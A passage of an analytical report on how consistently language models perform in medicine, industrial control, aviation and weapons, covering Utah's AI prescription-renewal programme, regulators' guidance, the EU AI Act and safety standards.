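A chatbot can give different advice about the same symptoms when someone repeats or rewords the question. In *ChatGPT Provides Inconsistent Risk-Stratification of Patients With Atraumatic Chest Pain* (2024), an early test of repetition, Heston and Lewis had GPT-4 assess each simulated patient five times. When each description contained 44 details, a majority of the five runs agreed on the type of diagnosis only 56% of the time. GPT-4 is now obsolete, so this figure is mainly of historical interest.

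Later studies focused on how patients' messages were worded. *The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina et al., 2025) added typos, extra spaces and uncertain or dramatic language to the messages without changing the medical facts. The models became 7% to 9% more likely to advise patients to manage the problem at home.

*ChatGPT Health Performance in a Structured Test of Triage Recommendations* (Ramaswamy et al., 2026) tested a consumer product on 60 written cases, each presented in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race or whether a relative played down the symptoms. ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of the emergencies. In borderline cases, the odds of its recommendation shifting were about 12 times as high when a friend or relative played down the symptoms, and most shifts were towards less urgent care.

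Real patients also leave out information. *Reliability of LLMs as Medical Assistants for the General Public* (Bean et al., 2026) gave 1,298 people written scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and where to seek care. Given the full scenario, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than people who didn't use them. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but the model's advice was to seek emergency care for one and to lie down in a dark room for the other.

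The models in that trial dated from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. But a hospital that tests an agent only on tidy case descriptions will still learn little about how it handles patients' own messages. The trial's chatbots only gave advice, so the closest evidence on agents that act on patient records is still Bellibatlu's study of small models.

### How Utah's renewal agent works

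Doctronic, a health technology company, runs the prescription-renewal agent under a 12-month contract with Utah. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), listed by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, reports that the state agreed not to enforce its unprofessional-conduct laws against Doctronic as long as the company keeps to the contract, though patients can still sue.

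The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) describes the procedure. A patient first proves their identity and photographs the label of their current medicine. The system matches the name and checks the prescription against Surescripts, a network that holds records of dispensed drugs. If Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose, the case goes to a physician. Otherwise the agent asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and laboratory tests. It then approves a 30-, 60- or 90-day supply or refers the case to a physician.

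The agent may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance. These limits restrict it to drugs that a clinician has already chosen, but it must still judge whether a drug remains suitable. Similar permission limits would have protected PocketOS's database.

Physicians check less as the programme grows.

| Phase | Patients | Physicians' check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
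| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month, afterwards |

The agreement lists measures for each phase, such as how often physicians agree with the agent, but the lists give no value that the agent must reach. By the rule of three, if physicians found no dangerous renewals among the first 250 patients, the state could be 95% confident that the rate was below 1.2%. Finding none among all 1,250 patients would lower this limit to 0.24%, which still allows up to 2,400 dangerous renewals per million. Both figures count one renewal per patient and assume that reviewers notice every error.

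Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check only 10% of cases in the second phase, fewer than in the agreement. That would mean 100 reviews instead of 1,000, so finding no errors in either phase would support an upper limit on the error rate of only about 0.86%.

The third phase would be poor at finding rare errors. If the agent handled 10,000 renewals a month and ten were dangerous, a 5% sample would have about a 40% chance of including at least one of them, and a 10% sample about 65%.

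### The first results from Utah

In May 2026, Utah published results from the first five months. Fierce Healthcare reports that the agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician asked for more information instead, a second physician reviewed the case. In 97% of the recommended renewals, at least one physician considered renewal appropriate.

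Out of 1,000 requests, the agent would recommend about 720 renewals. The first physician would question about 65 of these, the second would support about 43 of those 65, and about 22 would have neither physician's support. The agent would decline to renew the other 280. Physicians agreed with 69% of its decisions not to renew and considered the rest overly cautious, which would be about 87 of the 280.

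The 97% figure is biased in the agent's favor because the second physician saw only the cases that the first had questioned. The second opinion could therefore turn a disagreement into an agreement, but not the reverse. A fair test would also require a second physician to review a sample of the renewals that the first approved.

The reviewers worked for Doctronic and judged each case on the information the agent had collected. If the agent failed to ask about a fall or a new diagnosis, the reviewer might have no reason to object. The State of Utah reports in a presentation that clinicians agreed with the agent as often as with each other, and that an outside evaluation had begun. Agreement between clinicians is a sensible benchmark, but clinicians who all lack the same fact can agree on a wrong answer.

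These results also do not measure whether the agent is consistent across repeated runs. A physician who approves a recommendation from one run cannot know whether the agent would have made it again on another run, or if the patient had described a side effect differently. Doctronic could easily test this by replaying recorded cases with the patient's answers reworded.

About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page stated that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic rated the risk in its disagreements with physicians as minor to moderate at most. An outside team that tested the system by attacking it found possible weaknesses, but the state judged that the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

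A clinician had authorised each of those prescriptions, so the record reflects the performance of the agent and its reviewers together. The programme was still in its first phase after seven months, so it had covered fewer than 250 patients if the state kept to the agreement. An error that affects one patient in 1,000 would have at most a 22% chance of appearing in a group that small.

Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can adjust the system to approve more renewals. If the system approved all the cases in which physicians thought it was overly cautious, its coverage would rise from 72% to about 81%. But the adjusted system would be a new version, and the extra approvals would come from cases the current version treats as doubtful.

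The evidence before the launch was even weaker. Doctronic's application cites a study of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which the agent's treatment plan agreed with the clinician's 99.2% of the time. Urgent care mostly deals with new complaints, but a renewal depends on what has changed since a clinician chose the drug. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* describes an analysis in JAMA Health Forum that made a similar criticism and called for independent evaluation.

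### Missing health records and higher-risk drugs

Doctronic's agent can renew prescriptions without access to the patient's full health record. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) explains that the agent may therefore miss important information, because Surescripts shows which drugs a pharmacy dispensed but does not reliably show blood tests, blood pressure or a hospital's decision to stop a drug. Suppose a patient's kidneys have deteriorated without the patient knowing, and the usual dose is now too high. Even a perfectly consistent agent could approve the renewal every time, because it would not have this information.

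The office considered making access to records, or a free video appointment with a clinician, a condition of renewal. It instead required Doctronic to recommend these options and record why patients decline. By one estimate in the memorandum, 22.1% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, so a strict rule could exclude many of the people the programme is meant to help. The office also cites an estimate that links about 125,000 US deaths a year to patients not taking their medicines as prescribed.

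The office also defends the programme by comparing it with existing practice. Utah already lets pharmacists give an emergency refill without the prescriber's approval, and clinicians often renew prescriptions with little individual review. But the office concedes that a pharmacist can talk to the patient in person, and that missing information matters most in long-term illness, which is what the programme covers. The comparison supports a short emergency supply better than it supports repeated 90-day renewals.

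The list of about 190 drugs gives more protection because it excludes injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that require routine laboratory monitoring. However, the memorandum also proposes laboratory checks for four of the listed drugs: the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, the antiplatelet drug clopidogrel and the diuretic chlorthalidone. The original selection evidently included some drugs for which test results matter.

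For the first three of these, the office wants the agent to ask about bleeding, certain other medicines and planned procedures before each refill, and to refer the patient to a physician if any answer is yes. It would also require a physician's visit at about 90 days. It proposed removing flecainide, a drug for abnormal heart rhythms, and similar drugs. Conventional code can enforce most of these rules, so they would hold even when the model's judgement failed.

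The office also objected to Doctronic's terms of service, which denied liability for malpractice and limited damages to $200 or six months' fees, whichever was greater. It proposed to delete the malpractice clause and lift the limit for renewals under the programme. That would give the company a stronger financial reason to find its own errors.

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote in April that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards, and called for the programme's immediate suspension. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) pointed out in reply that a physician was still reviewing every refill. That addresses the board's concern about the first phase, but not about the later ones.

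### New Utah programmes and the FDA

Utah has since made an agreement with a second company, Legion, for mental-health renewals, and in October 2026 it approved three more programmes. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) lists them as acne treatment, prescription refills and care plans for pelvic floor therapy. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* that all three could eventually operate without human review.

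Nolla Health runs the acne programme, the first in which AI issues an initial prescription. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of physician review. A first prescription is a harder decision than a renewal, because no clinician has yet diagnosed the condition or seen how the patient responds to the drug.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that diagnoses or treats disease as a medical device. A 2016 law exempts some software that supports clinicians, but only if the clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. An agent that acts without a clinician does not qualify for that exemption.

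In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, autonomous software that checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease without a clinician interpreting them. Before the trial, the developer set targets of 85% for sensitivity (the share of patients with the disease whom the software detects) and 82.5% for specificity (the share of patients without it whom the software clears). The trial enrolled 900 patients, and the software achieved 87.2% and 90.7%. The FDA also lets makers of AI devices seek advance approval for planned updates if they specify how they will test the updates, which partly addresses the problem of frequent new versions.

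Utah's AI prescription programme does not have FDA approval. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that federal law does not technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but that the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene. Utah can waive its own rules but not federal ones, so the programme depends on the FDA continuing not to intervene.

### Industrial plants

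In December 2025, nine security agencies from seven countries published joint guidance on AI in operational technology, the computers that monitor and control physical equipment such as pumps, dams and power grids. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) led the work with its Australian counterpart. The guidance, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), distinguishes language models from smaller machine-learning models that predict one quantity or recognise one kind of fault.

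The smaller models typically run close to the equipment. Some controllers use them to detect anomalies, and others use them to estimate from past sensor data when a machine will need maintenance. Language models usually run on the business network, for instance with data exported from the plant. According to the guidance, language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings, because AI may be too unreliable for critical decisions and can invent plausible information.

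The agencies leave room for some AI control, but they advise operators to limit it where no person is involved and warn that problems can escalate before anyone notices. A plant should be able to return to conventional automation or manual control, and should set thresholds for doing so. Data should flow out of the control network to the AI without giving the AI a permanent connection back in. A language model could then recommend that engineers inspect a pump, but could not stop the pump.

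Advice of this kind can still cause harm if most alarms are false. The agencies tell operators to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real faults. Suppose one reading in 1,000 shows a real fault. A model that detects 99% of faults but also raises an alarm for 1% of normal readings would produce about ten false alarms for every true one, and operators might start to ignore them all.

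The guidance is voluntary and sets no maximum error rate. In its worked example, a model that predicts generator failures must reduce downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%, but the safety requirement is only that false alarms be "rare". The binding limits come from standards such as IEC 61508, whose failure rates apply to a safety function whether or not it contains AI. CISA and its partners acknowledge that AI systems may not meet these limits.

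There is little public evidence on how consistently language models perform in plant control. The agencies base their advice on the technology's known weaknesses, not on failure rates measured in plants. This approach is reasonable when an error could release toxic gas, but it doesn't give developers a numerical reliability target.

Nuclear regulators take a similar position. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), by the regulators of the United States, Britain and Canada, proposes that scrutiny should depend on the consequences of a failure and on how much autonomy the AI has. It does not set a separate failure rate for AI. In practice, language models are used modestly. Staff at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, for example, use one to search technical documents. An error could still mislead an engineer, but the model has no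 control over the reactor.

### Aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sorts AI by its relationship with the people who use it, according to a summary it gave to a conference of aviation authorities in September (EASA, 2026).

| Level | Role of the AI |
|---|---|
| 0 | Collects and analyses information, with no link to a decision |
| 1 | Helps a person to obtain information, analyse it or decide |
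| 2 | Makes some decisions or takes some actions under human oversight |
| 3 | Operates with limited or no human intervention at the time |

In November 2025 EASA proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, they cover levels 1 and 2 and only two kinds of machine learning. These are supervised learning, where a model learns from examples with known answers, such as labelled pictures of runways, and unsupervised learning, where it finds patterns in unlabelled data. EASA left generative AI, including language models, for a later extension.

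Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes EASA as saying it is "initially limiting the criticality level of AI systems" and preventing safety-related systems from continuing to learn in use. A model that has stopped learning is easier to assess because the version in service is the one the developer tested. EASA also says AI must not lower aviation's safety expectations, so the limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours still applies to the aircraft's functions.

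In June 2026, EASA published a draft of further guidance that adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and level 3. The draft is for consultation and does not permit anyone to fly such systems. EASA planned to discuss language models at a conference in September, which suggests its work on them is at an early stage.

Companies and authorities are exploring AI for assisting pilots and air traffic controllers, predicting maintenance needs and analysing safety data. For each use, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency expects evidence that the system performs its function within a declared operational domain, including in abnormal situations and at the edges of that domain. Such a domain is hard to declare for a general-purpose agent.

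Language models may reach aviation sooner through the tools engineers use. EASA's summary explains that a tool may need no approval of its own if someone fully and independently verifies its output. An agent could therefore draft aircraft software if the usual tests and reviews then covered every line, just as a proof can come from an untrusted source if a proof checker verifies it. If engineers relied on the agent's output without those tests and reviews, the agent would need a level of assurance that matched the risk.

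EASA also warns that putting a person "in the loop" is not enough, because people may trust the system too much or too little. Applicants must show that the person has a realistic role, with suitable training, alerts and a way to take over.

The US FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* separates learned AI, which stays fixed after training, from learning AI, which keeps changing in use. The FAA plans to begin with lower-risk uses and extend its methods as it gains experience. Like EASA, it has not set a looser failure limit for AI.

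### The dispute over reliability in weapons

The military already uses Anthropic's models for intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations, according to *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused to allow two other uses: mass surveillance of Americans, and fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no person involved.

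Amodei objects to the weapons mainly because of reliability, whereas his objection to the surveillance is about democratic values. He wrote that frontier AI systems are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons" and that they lack the judgement of trained troops. He did not rule out such weapons for ever and accepted that they might prove critical to national defence. He said that Anthropic had offered to work with the department on improving reliability, but that the department had not accepted.

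He gave no error rate and did not say how reliable the models would need to be. Public evidence on consistency in military work is also limited. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth, 2024) tested the advice of five models in a simulated crisis. All five gave substantially different recommendations when asked the same question again. For most of the models, rewording the question at temperature zero could change the advice more than random sampling did. Those models are now old, and advising on strategy is a different task from identifying a target, but the study is a reason to require repeated and reworded tests before a model influences the use of force.

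Testing a weapon is also harder than testing a refund agent because the enemy tries to change the conditions in which the weapon is used. A model that recognises tanks in a test may face decoys, camouflage or damage to its sensors in battle. A low error rate in past engagements would therefore be weaker evidence about the next one. Stopping is not always a safe fallback, since a defensive weapon that does nothing may let a missile through.

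The US government mainly objects to suppliers deciding how the military uses AI. Amodei says the Department of War, as the government now calls the Department of Defense, insisted on contracts that allow "any lawful use". Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February 2026 that it had no interest in autonomous weapons without human involvement, but would not let a company dictate its operational decisions. A military that relies on a supplier's model also has reason to worry that the supplier might restrict the model during an operation. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, a California court ruled against one government designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk in August 2026, but a US federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation in September.

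US policy does not ban fully autonomous weapons. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires that weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires realistic testing, and senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The directive sets no maximum rate of mistaken attacks, so the reviewing officials must decide what evidence is enough.

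The two sides are therefore partly answering different questions. The government argues that elected officials and commanders, not a supplier, should have the final decision, while Amodei argues that the models are unreliable. Accepting one argument does not settle the other. If the department published test results and the error rates it would accept, outsiders could at least judge the technical part of the dispute.

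Mary Cummings, a former US Navy fighter pilot who now studies autonomous systems at George Mason University, goes further than Anthropic. In *Prohibiting Generative AI in Any Form of Weapon Control* (2025), she argues that governments should forbid the use of generative AI to control, direct, guide or govern any weapon. Her main reason is that such models invent facts and reason incorrectly, and a single such error could kill civilians or a country's own troops.

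Anthropic's limit applies only when no person is involved, while her ban would also cover weapons that a person supervises. Research on automation bias supports that wider scope, as does the fact that an operator under attack may have only seconds to object. A ban on a type of model is also easier to enforce than a limit on errors that nobody can measure in advance.

Her ban would remain in force even if a generative model came to make fewer fatal mistakes than the alternatives. It also would not stop a military from using another unreliable technology. A performance standard would avoid both problems, but only if testers could reproduce the conditions of war well enough to apply it. It is doubtful that they could do this for target selection, so the case for her ban is stronger there than for tasks such as checking a weapon's maintenance records, which the ban does not cover.

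### Accuracy and robustness in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act regulates AI according to how it is used. Its high-risk category includes AI safety components in water, gas and electricity supplies, systems that triage emergency patients, and AI in many medical devices that need outside approval. The Act excludes systems used solely for military, defence or national security purposes, so it is not relevant to the dispute over weapons. Its requirements take effect in aviation through separate rules, and EASA's 2025 proposal is a step towards those rules.

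Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness, and to perform consistently on both throughout their life. Developers must state the system's accuracy, and how they measured it, in the instructions for use. The system must also be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, which developers can achieve through backups or fail-safe plans.

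Consistency here mainly means that performance must not deteriorate over time. A triage system that sends 95% of patients to the right level of care every month could pass a monthly accuracy check even if the same patient would get different advice on a second attempt. A regulator could treat that variation as a lack of robustness, but the article does not specify a measure such as pass^k or require repeated runs.

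The Act sets no minimum accuracy. Article 9 requires developers of high-risk systems to define measures and probabilistic thresholds that suit the system's purpose, then test the system against them. The developer of an ambulance-dispatch agent has to choose an acceptable rate of wrong addresses and justify it. This is more demanding than Utah's lists of measures, which include no values, but two developers could choose different rates for the same work.

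These duties do not apply yet. Changes agreed in 2026 delayed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists directly, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval. One reason for the delay was that European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that developers need to show compliance.

### Functional-safety standards for AI

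Standards bodies have also begun to adapt functional safety, the discipline behind IEC 61508, to AI. ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, divides AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are enough for the first class. The second needs extra methods, which developers can identify. For the third, nobody has yet identified sufficient methods. A language model would be hard to place in either of the first two classes, because nobody can trace its billions of weights to requirements.

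That document is a technical report, so it contains information but no requirements. A planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to provide them. Under ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), which covers road vehicles, developers are to derive safety requirements for the AI from the hazards of the whole vehicle, then collect evidence that the AI meets them. The specification does not set a single error rate for all models.

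Neither TR 5469 nor PAS 8800 sets a separate failure limit for AI. The limits still come from the older standards and apply to the complete safety function. Developers have no agreed method for showing that a language model meets its share of the limit.

### The four fields compared

Medicine has gone furthest in letting language models influence decisions about individual people, although evidence shows that the wording of the input can change their advice. Part of the reason is that not using them can also cause harm, since a patient who cannot get a prescription renewed may go without treatment. In industrial plants and aircraft, conventional automation usually does the safety-critical work already, so there is less to gain from replacing it.

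| Field | What language models do in 2026 | Evidence on consistency | What the responsible bodies allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Advise patients; recommend prescription renewals in Utah | Advice changes with repetition and wording; Utah measures agreement with physicians, not repeated runs | Utah allows renewals of about 190 drugs, at first with a physician's approval for each; the FDA has not intervened |
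| Industrial control | Analyse business data and exported plant data; search documents at a nuclear plant | Little public evidence from plants | Voluntary guidance advises against any role in safety decisions; ordinary failure limits still apply |
| Aviation | Mostly exploratory support for staff and engineers | Regulators ask for evidence for each use; no established method for language models | EASA's proposal covers simpler machine learning of limited criticality and leaves generative AI for later |
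| Weapons | Analyse intelligence, run simulations and support planning | Older models gave varying advice in simulated crises; no public error rates for targeting | US policy allows autonomous weapons after testing and review; Anthropic refuses to supply models for fully autonomous ones |
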